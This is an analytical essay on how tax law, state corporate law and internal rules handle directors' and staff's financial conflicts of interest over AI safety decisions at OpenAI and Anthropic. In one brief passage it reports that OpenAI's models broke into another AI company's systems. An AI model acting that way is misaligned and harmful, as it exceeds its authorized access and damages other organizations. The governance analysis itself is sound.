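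Long before Congress passed section 4958, the IRS had to decide whether charities could give staff a share of the proceeds without violating the ban on private inurement. Most of these rulings concern hospitals, which depend on skilled doctors who can take their patients elsewhere.

In Revenue Ruling 69-383 (1969), the IRS let a hospital keep its tax exemption while paying a radiologist a fixed percentage of his department's income. The two sides had bargained at arm's length, the radiologist did not control the hospital, and he earned no more than radiologists doing similar work elsewhere. The agency warned that a charity could still lose its exemption if percentage pay turned its main activity into a joint venture with its doctors or served to distribute profits to the people in charge.

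In 1991 the IRS took a much stricter view in an internal legal memorandum, GCM 39862. Medicare had begun paying hospitals a fixed amount per case, and many had spare capacity and were competing for the doctors who could fill it. Some sold the right to a department's net revenue, such as that of outpatient surgery, for a number of years to partnerships of their own doctors. The agency's lawyers concluded that these sales endangered the hospitals' tax exemptions even at a fair price, because the hospitals gained no new facility or service, did not need the capital, and had mainly given their doctors a reason to send patients. The lawyers compared the doctors' income to dividends on stock, which a charity may not pay.

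That comparison would rule out staff shares in any charity's venture if read broadly, but the hospital deals were different. The doctors had bought part of the hospital's own earnings, whereas shareholders in a taxable subsidiary receive the subsidiary's profits, and the charity keeps whatever its own shares earn. OpenAI's investors and staff also brought money and labour that the charity did not otherwise have. The lawyers had found no such contribution in the hospital deals. The memorandum's view of insiders has also weakened. It generally treated doctors on a hospital's staff as insiders, whereas the congressional report on section 4958 limited the new tax to doctors with substantial influence.

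Later rulings depended on who controls a venture. Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998) compares two charities that each put a hospital into a company owned jointly with a for-profit partner. In the approved version, the charity appoints three of the five directors, the governing documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and an independent firm manages the hospital. In the other, each side appoints three directors, no provision puts charitable purposes first, and the for-profit partner's subsidiary manages the hospital. The second charity loses its exemption because it cannot ensure that the hospital serves the public first.

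The Tax Court applied similar reasoning in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999). A nonprofit's only activity was its share in a surgery centre, held in partnership with a for-profit company. The two sides had equal power over the partnership, and an affiliate of the company managed the centre under a long-term contract. The court held that the nonprofit had given up effective control to partners with no duty to put charity before profit, and it denied it tax exemption. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in 2001.

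Tax law treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own, so a charity can lose its exemption because of what its partnership does. A corporation is a separate taxpayer, and the IRS doesn't usually attribute its business to a shareholder that stays out of daily management. The joint venture rulings therefore mattered more directly to OpenAI before October 2025, because its main operating entities were then partnerships and limited liability companies.

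In section 4958, Congress also allowed Treasury to tax an insider's share of a charity's revenue as an excess benefit when the arrangement amounts to inurement, but only as far as regulations provide. In August 1998, Treasury proposed standards for deals that let an insider's pay grow without a proportional contribution to the charity's purpose. Commenters gave conflicting advice, and the final regulations of 2002 left that part blank. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2019) still listed it as "[Reserved]", and Treasury never completed it.

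The ordinary comparison with fair value applies in place of the abandoned standard. The IRS added that an insider's share of revenue can be inurement even when the amount is reasonable, though it expected most such cases to fail the fair value test too. The abandoned standard would have suited stock rather well, since shares can multiply in value without their holder doing any extra work. But it is doubtful that it would have covered stock in a subsidiary, because the statute refers to revenue from the charity's own activities.

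### The former capped-profit structure

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped staff and investors' returns, and any excess was to go to the charity. According to Ebrahim, Microsoft's cap was 100 times its first investment of $1 billion, so it would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* treats OpenAI and Anthropic as leading examples of "aligned structuring", business designs that distribute control and cash so that the public interest comes before profit.

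The fullest legal account is a 2024 article in *Tax Notes*, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. A summary for a wider audience, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), describes how the charity's board controlled the company that managed the for-profit partnership as its general partner. Outsiders and employees who invested had to accept the cap on returns and sign an agreement that the board would govern the partnership in line with the charity's purposes. Those terms gave the charity control of the venture and a written priority for its mission, as the approved hospital in Revenue Ruling 98-15 had.

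Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought that even a carefully designed structure fails if directors neglect their duties to the charity, and that the sums available to staff and investors put heavy pressure on directors to neglect them. They noted that most of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 were independent and had no interest in the for-profit entities. A new board could try to change the charity's purposes, but the procedures for doing so usually involve notifying regulators, and the charity's existing assets would have to remain charitable.

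Section 4958 may have applied less clearly to the old structure than to the new one. The control test for a partnership considers only profits and capital, not the power to manage. Not For Private Gain, relying on 2023 press reports, put the charity's former stake at about 2 percent, plus its right to everything above the caps. Unless that right was worth more than half of the profits, the charity did not "control" the partnership for the purposes of the tax, although it ran the partnership completely. The reorganization reduced the charity's authority over the business but gave it stock with all the votes for directors, which probably brought executives' pay more clearly within section 4958.

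### California's rules and a Delaware charity

California has two statutes on charity directors that are stricter than federal law in some respects. They apply to what the state calls a nonprofit public benefit corporation, which is a charity, not a for-profit PBC.

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code limits "interested persons" to 49 percent of a charity's board. These are people the charity has paid for work in the past 12 months, not counting reasonable fees for serving as directors, and their close relatives. Because the limit concerns pay from the charity itself, a director whose salary and stock come from a subsidiary would not obviously count.

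Section 5233 covers self-dealing, meaning a transaction to which the charity is a party and in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. The transaction stands if the attorney general approves it. It also stands if the charity entered it for its own benefit, the terms were fair, and a majority of the directors in office approved it without counting the interested director's vote. Before approving it, those directors must know about the interest and have looked into whether the charity could reasonably get a better deal. A court can make the interested director hand over profits or return property. The statute exempts decisions on directors' and officers' pay and, like section 4958, does not reach a vote on whether to release an AI system.

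Neither statute appears to bind the OpenAI Foundation, because both govern charities organized under California law and OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties. California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and the 2025 agreement states that this authority covers OpenAI. But the agreement describes the Foundation directors' duties of loyalty and care as duties under Delaware law.

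Section 5227's cap on paid directors would change little if it applied, because only Altman was an executive among the eight Foundation directors OpenAI listed after the reorganization. The self-dealing rule would matter more, because it requires a search for a better deal. Delaware has no cap on paid directors, and its section 144 protects a contract with an interested director if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith or if its terms are fair.

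### When a PBC director owns stock

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law has a special rule for directors of for-profit PBCs who own shares. It also imposes the balancing duty that Anthropic described in its registration statement. An informed and disinterested balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

Under Section 365(c), in wording Delaware adopted in 2020, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless the stock would create a conflict in an ordinary company. For example, a director who holds preferred shares might favour a sale that pays preferred shareholders and leaves the others nothing.

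One practical reason for the rule is that founders and investors usually hold large stakes in the companies whose boards they join. Without section 365(c), a lawsuit could challenge almost any balancing decision on the ground that the directors were not disinterested. Owning stock tends to bring a director's interests closer to those of the stockholders she serves. In a PBC, she must also weigh the interests of other people, and her stock gives her no stake in their welfare. Thompson would call this a conflict of interest, and a more serious one the larger her holding. Under section 365(c), the size of the holding alone makes no difference, so a director of Anthropic with $10 billion in its stock is as free to vote on delaying a risky model as one with $10,000.

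OpenAI Group may be a partial exception. On safety and security issues, the 2025 agreement requires its board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Section 365(c) arguably does not protect a director who owns stock in such a vote, because the vote involves no balancing of interests. No court has settled whether the stock would then count as a conflict.

The table sets out the rules for the people most likely to influence a safety judgment. Each company's own policies may go further.

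| Person | Section 4958 | State law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Applies automatically to benefits from the Foundation, and to those from OpenAI Group if the Foundation controls it | Delaware duty of loyalty to the charity, under the supervision of the Delaware and California attorneys general; California's two statutes probably don't apply |
| Company director with no seat at a charity | At OpenAI Group, applies only if the director has substantial influence over the Foundation; does not apply at Anthropic | Delaware duties; under section 365(c), stock alone creates no conflict in balancing decisions |
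| Executive | Applies to Altman as a Foundation director; uncertain for other OpenAI executives; does not apply at Anthropic | Delaware duties of corporate officers; section 365(c) mentions only directors |
| Safety researcher | Almost never applies at OpenAI; does not apply at Anthropic | No rule specific to stockholding; mainly the employment contract and company policy |
| Anthropic trustee | Does not apply, because no charity controls Anthropic | The trust's own terms and Delaware trust law; section 365(c) does not apply, since a trustee is not a company director |

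## OpenAI's conflict rules for directors and staff

Neither tax law nor Delaware corporate law stops a director who owns company stock from voting on whether to release an AI system, so any rule against it has to come from the organization itself. OpenAI announced such a rule in 2019, when it first gave staff and investors a financial stake. Its October 2025 reorganization abolished the kind of stake the rule covered, and OpenAI has published no replacement rule.

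### Before anyone held a stake

The founding documents in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, ruled out capital stock, so no director could own part of the organization. The bylaws, like section 144 of Delaware's corporate law, let OpenAI do business with a director, or with a company in which a director had a financial interest, if disinterested directors approved the deal or the deal was fair. The interested director could attend the meeting and vote.

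The bylaws set stricter rules for the audit committee. Once OpenAI's yearly revenue reached $2 million, the committee could not include staff or anyone with a material financial interest in a company that did business with OpenAI. Directors and officers also had to follow any conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI adopted.

### Capped stakes and a voting rule

By March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that most of them would work for a new partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by the charity's board. Investors and employees could become limited partners, who share in the profits without running the business, and three rules governed their stakes.

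The first was the cap on returns, which OpenAI negotiated with each partner in advance. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. If someone invested $1 million and their share of the profits would otherwise have been $250 million, they would receive $100 million and the charity would receive the other $150 million. OpenAI did not say what caps applied to employees.

A profit cap has little effect on a partner's incentives until the partner's profits get close to it. If postponing a product would cost a partner $10 million, a cap doesn't change that loss unless the partner has already reached the limit. Weiss (2026) argued that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when the holders have strategic aims or can benefit through indirect channels. For example, a director who owned part of a company that sold chips to OpenAI could profit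 from OpenAI's growth without any cap.

Under the second rule, all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed a warning about this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. The term made it harder for staff to complain if a cautious decision cost them money, but they still had a financial reason to hope for a less cautious one. OpenAI announced no rule barring an engineer with a capped stake from judging the safety of a system whose release would make the stake more valuable.

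Under the third rule, only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions in which the limited partners' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and staff. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Three of the eight were employees: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman.

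This voting rule was much stricter than section 365(c) of Delaware's corporate law, under which owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. OpenAI's rule barred directors with stakes from voting whenever a conflict was possible. If three of the eight directors had held stakes when the board had to decide whether to postpone a profitable but risky system, only the other five should have voted.

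In the announcement, OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether a decision involved a possible conflict, or whether directors with stakes could take part in the discussion. Stakes in other companies did not count, even if those companies sold to OpenAI. The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a director, had invested in the partnership, and OpenAI didn't explain whether that counted as his own stake. OpenAI also reserved the right to change the arrangements "as the world changes".

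### The conflict policy of March 2024

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. It also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, added board committees, and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns.

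Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported that the board gave few details of the changes, and noted that Altman was a prolific investor in other companies. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether directors have to sell a conflicting investment, disclose it or recuse themselves. They also can't tell whether the policy applies to employees' OpenAI stock, which is by far the most common financial interest in the company.

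Altman rejoined the board that month, and three new outside directors joined, according to OpenAI (2024). One was Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* pointed out that Simo served on the board while it pursued the restructuring and later took an executive job at OpenAI. An outside director can thus help decide a company's structure and then go to work there, which a test of independence at the time of the decision would not catch.

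Altman also sat on the board's Safety and Security Committee until OpenAI reorganized it in September 2024. After that, the chief executive no longer helped decide whether his own company's safety work was good enough.

### From capped interests to ordinary stock

The October 2025 recapitalization ended the profit caps. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the OpenAI Foundation all received regular equity, which grows in proportion to the company's value. The investor in the earlier example, whose share came to $250 million, would now keep all of it. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps then in force, so outsiders cannot work out how much their removal was worth to investors or staff.

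Replacing capped profit shares with ordinary stock changed the conflict of interest little for people whose stakes were far below their caps, but it gave anyone near or above a cap a reason to want the company to grow again. OpenAI wanted to raise more capital and to attract and keep skilled employees, and ordinary stock is easier to value and sell than a capped share of a partnership's profits.

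The Foundation's own finances also changed. It holds a warrant that requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years. Measured from October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion, that would mean a valuation of roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain warned that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and so bias its safety committee.

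The warrant rewards growth, but it is less clear that it rewards haste, because OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires. A rushed release that raised the price in 2027 but led to a disaster in 2030 would probably leave the Foundation worse off. The directors have no personal claim on the Foundation's money, though they may well want a larger budget for its charitable work.

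### The agreements with two attorneys general

California and Delaware each set conditions before agreeing not to object to the recapitalization. California's conditions are in the memorandum of understanding OpenAI signed with the state's Attorney General on October 27, 2025. A day later, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed very similar conditions.

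The most important condition is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this duty in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

If a company director owned $50 million of OpenAI stock and the board had to decide whether to hold back a model after worrying test results, the 2019 rule would have barred that director from voting. The 2025 condition lets the director vote but requires them to disregard the decision's effect on the stock's value. Not For Private Gain called this duty the most important concession the attorneys general obtained, and it gives them a legal standard to apply. But the duty is harder to enforce than a voting ban, because a director's reasons are hard to prove, while a ban requires only a list of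 shareholders.

The new duty also covers fewer decisions. The 2019 rule applied whenever the mission and the partners' interests might conflict on any subject. Outside safety and security, company directors now only have to balance interests, as in any PBC. Not For Private Gain criticized the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so it is hard to know whether the term covers a decision to spend less on safety research or to sign a military contract.

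The duty also depends on the wording of the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its mission statement, dropping the references to safety from the version in its tax filings, and quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, who read the changes as a signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. The changes probably matter less to the directors' legal duty than they might appear to, because the California agreement refers to the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, which the Delaware announcement described as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its own mission, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees.

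The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 15, 2024 board resolution defining the committee's powers is public.

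In May 2026, Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. He added that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed or why.

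The committee members are part-time directors, so they depend on other people to examine OpenAI's systems. The agreement obliges the company to lend the Foundation any staff it reasonably requires, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of employees dedicated to overseeing the company. If the committee relies on borrowed researchers and engineers, much of its information comes from people who may own OpenAI stock. The mission-only duty does not bind these employees, since it applies only to directors and committee members.

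The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but he can observe its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. Both states also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board.

California asked for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. If "current" refers to people who were directors in October 2025, one of them had to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI's description of its structure fits that reading, since it refers to a second director who will "transition". Delaware asked only that the Foundation have two such directors, including the chair, which it can also do by recruiting someone new.

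**Training and policies.** Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer, on the duties they owe to each board. The California agreement also includes a promise of "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across OpenAI, but sets no minimum for their contents. The company cannot amend its corporate governance guidelines without the Foundation's written approval.

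### Independence and directors' shares

The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or a member of management and must, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board thus decides whether its own members are independent.

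Neither state's published conditions limit how many shares a director may own, or require directors to disclose their holdings to the public or abstain from votes that could affect the share price. A large block of OpenAI stock seems like an interest that could compromise a director's judgment, but the board could decide otherwise. Even if the board found that a director who owned shares was not independent, that director could still serve and vote as long as most of the others were independent.

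OpenAI easily complies with a narrow reading of the test, because Altman is the only director who works for the company, but it may not comply with a broader one. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six sit on the company's board. That leaves three of the nine Foundation directors on that board without such ties, two short of a majority.

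| Foundation director | Seat on the company's board | Reported commercial ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in suppliers and partners such as Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer; owns equity in the chipmaker Cerebras |
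| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None on Not For Private Gain's list |
| Zico Kolter | Non-voting observer | None on Not For Private Gain's list |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Joined after Not For Private Gain's count |

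These ties differ in strength. BNY could presumably buy similar software from another developer, so Vince's position gives him little reason to want one particular model released. Sierra's products depend much more on OpenAI's models, and Taylor, who runs Sierra, chairs both of OpenAI's boards. A customer's interests also differ from a shareholder's, because a customer wants good models at low prices and may suffer more if a model turns out to be unsafe.

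OpenAI has not published a list of which directors own its stock. Only Altman's position is well documented, and he holds no shares directly. It has not been publicly confirmed whether the other ten own any. The November 2023 board was largely disinterested, but that offers little guidance because almost all of its members have since left. If OpenAI goes public, its registration statement will have to show how many shares each director of the company owns.

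### One mission, two boards

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, and the Foundation announced that he would also serve on the safety committee. Like Kolter, he became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation now has 11 directors, two of whom have no vote at the company.

OpenAI argues that the overlap helps keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned, and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans in detail, whereas a separate board would depend on what the company chose to tell it. Two boards that disagreed could also paralyse the company or end up in court.

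Critics think the overlap defeats the purpose of having a charity in control. *Not For Private Gain* argued in 2025 that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors would be effectively meaningless, and would mainly strengthen those same directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. It did not claim that the directors were disloyal, but it doubted that even conscientious people could always keep the two roles apart.

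The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's scorecard from October 2026, judged that Christiano's appointment met the agreement's requirement but was "the bare minimum". The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and the group suspected a public relations move. The timing does not show whether Christiano will be a good overseer, however, and the safety committee needs his knowledge of the subject.

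Another safety researcher, replying to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to act with less integrity. This is one person's opinion, but people can hesitate to criticize an organization because they belong to it, and rules on owning shares would not address that conflict.

If all 11 directors vote, a majority is six, so the two Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, need the votes of at least four colleagues who also sit on the company's board. They may have more influence on the safety committee. The three other directors whom OpenAI named to it in 2024 and who remained after that September all sit on the company's board today. If they still serve on the committee, Kolter and Christiano need to persuade only one of them.

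### Altman's interests

Altman has often said he has no direct equity stake in OpenAI. He repeated this under oath in May 2026 and confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". Transformer reported that he was not taking equity in the recapitalized company.

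His investments in other companies are far larger than his known interest in OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on press reports of court filings, values his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. His stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has held talks about selling power to OpenAI, accounts for about $1.7 billion of that. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that a deal with Helion had made her uneasy, according to California Insider. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, also owns part of Helion.

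The scorecard also described a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned equity in Cerebras. The scorecard called such deals a pattern of self-dealing. But the three men's equity alone does not show that OpenAI overpaid, and Delaware's section 144 may protect the contract.

These investments could matter for safety as well as for contract prices. A company that trains fewer or smaller models needs fewer chips and less electricity, so a slowdown at OpenAI could hurt its suppliers and their investors. This is one of Weiss's indirect channels. The effect is probably weaker than that of direct equity, because a fusion or chip company also depends on its other customers and on whether its technology works.

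In a Vanity Fair interview published on October 5, 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would put its mission first even after a stock market listing, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He thinks that the mission and strong returns are compatible, but that the mission takes priority if they conflict. Asked what would happen if missed profit targets pushed the share price down, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He added that OpenAI was prepared to increase its revenue more slowly than it could.

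Altman said that not taking stock had been a mistake and "trust-destroying", because most people don't think that way about money. The usual argument favors disinterested leaders, but he has a point, since outsiders can more easily allow for a motive they recognize. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Under Thompson's definition, this kind of ambition is also a secondary interest, and selling shares doesn't remove it.

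His promise is broader than the mission-only duty, which would not stop a future board from putting returns first in a dispute over prices or advertising. Altman would also lose little directly if the shares fell. The employees who build and test OpenAI's models would lose much more, and no published rule requires them to disclose their stock or recuse themselves from safety judgments because of it.

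## Anthropic's trustees without shares and staff with them

To keep the financial interests of its founders and staff in check, Anthropic lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares, elect four of its seven directors.

### How the trust got its majority

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only stockholders elect the directors, so a director who disappoints them may lose the seat. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 to change who elects its directors, and issued a special class of stock, Class T, only to the trust. Anthropic wrote that it wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Lawyers who helped design the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that Anthropic saw it as "a kind of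 modest experiment".

The trust's voting rights grew in stages. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that Anthropic then announced that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. That majority lasted only weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

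That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred stock had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei owned about 240 million shares, but section 365(c) of Delaware's corporate law would probably still have let him cast the deciding vote on whether to delay a model. While the seat stayed empty, the trust's right to elect a majority had little effect.

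Zinner's diagram of the final prospectus Anthropic gave investors also shows that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four sitting trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

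Half of the trustees were new. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's in October, four weeks before the shares began trading. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee by late October. Trustees who come and go this quickly have little time to learn how a complicated company works, and they depend on the company for much of what they know.

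Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, read the registration statement closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Fontaine can judge whether a board is doing its job, but they would need someone else to assess the quality of a safety test.

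Trustees elect new trustees by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, according to Zinner. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which can presumably object but does not vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most board seats. An odd side effect of the trust's power is that a founder with some $20 billion in stock can sit on the committee that hears first about new trustees.

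The trustees choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out. But if the early trustees were poorly chosen, they could choose poor successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

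### What "financially disinterested" covers

In the registration statement it filed in October 2026, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". This means they hold no Anthropic equity and are independent of its managers and investors. A trustee would therefore lose no money if the share price halved after the board delayed a model, while an engineer might lose many millions of dollars.

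Trustees who are barred from holding equity could still be paid a fee. A fixed cash fee doesn't rise with the share price, so it would create a much weaker conflict of interest than stock. But a trustee who valued the fee, or the prestige of the position, would have a reason to stay on good terms with the fellow trustees who decide each year whether to renew the appointment.

Philanthropy is a less obvious source of conflict. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their stock to philanthropic causes, and some of the people best qualified to be trustees run charities that might receive some of it. Shah's employer works in global health, a field that large donors often support. His position does not imply that he has done anything wrong, but under Thompson's definition, the prospect of a grant to an organization one leads is a secondary interest, and the grant's value would depend on Anthropic's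 share price.

The requirement applies only to the trustees, so the directors they elect may own stock. Trustees who wanted a board without financial stakes would have to elect directors who have none.

### What the trust cannot do

The trustees advise Anthropic and elect and remove their four directors. Under the company's registration statement, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The board oversees the managers, who decide how to build and sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

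If tests suggested that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and the managers still wanted to release it, the trustees could not order them to stop. They could urge the board to act and, if their directors refused, replace those directors. Finding four willing and qualified replacements could easily take longer than a product launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can order the company to halt a release.

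It's unclear whether Anthropic's board would decide on the release of a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on this. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both of them.

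The trustees' powers go beyond electing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German by Bilanz, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In the charter from just before the listing, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or selling a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to intervene through the directors they elect.

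The trustees can also speak publicly through the commentary by the trust that closes Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. If they thought the company was neglecting its mission, they could use the commentary to warn outsiders, although it appears in the company's own publication.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on its profits, and the other three exist only for their votes.

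| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | Yes | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
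| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which also elects the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole. If the founders vote together, they win any such vote, even if every other stockholder opposes them. Their 50.1 percent does not affect the trust's four seats, because only the Class T share carries a vote on those.

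**Class N.** After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, before the underwriters' extra shares diluted both slightly. They own more than a quarter of the company together and cannot vote on who directs it. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, so their lack of votes limits a serious conflict, since a supplier that controlled its customer's board could press it to buy more. Suppliers still have some influence through contracts that set conditions for financing and payment. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund of its own. If Class N stock passes to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes Class A. (OpenAI's Class N stock is almost the reverse, because it appoints that company's entire board.)

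**Class F.** The founders own roughly 9 percent of Anthropic by value and control just over half of the general vote. A majority of the founders who remain in their jointly owned company decides how to cast the Class F share's votes. If no majority agrees, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders were deadlocked and Class A holders backed a proposal by 70 percent to 30, the Class F votes would also split 70 to 30, and the public would in effect decide.

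The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders left for 90 days. If only three remained, two who agreed could therefore control the general vote.

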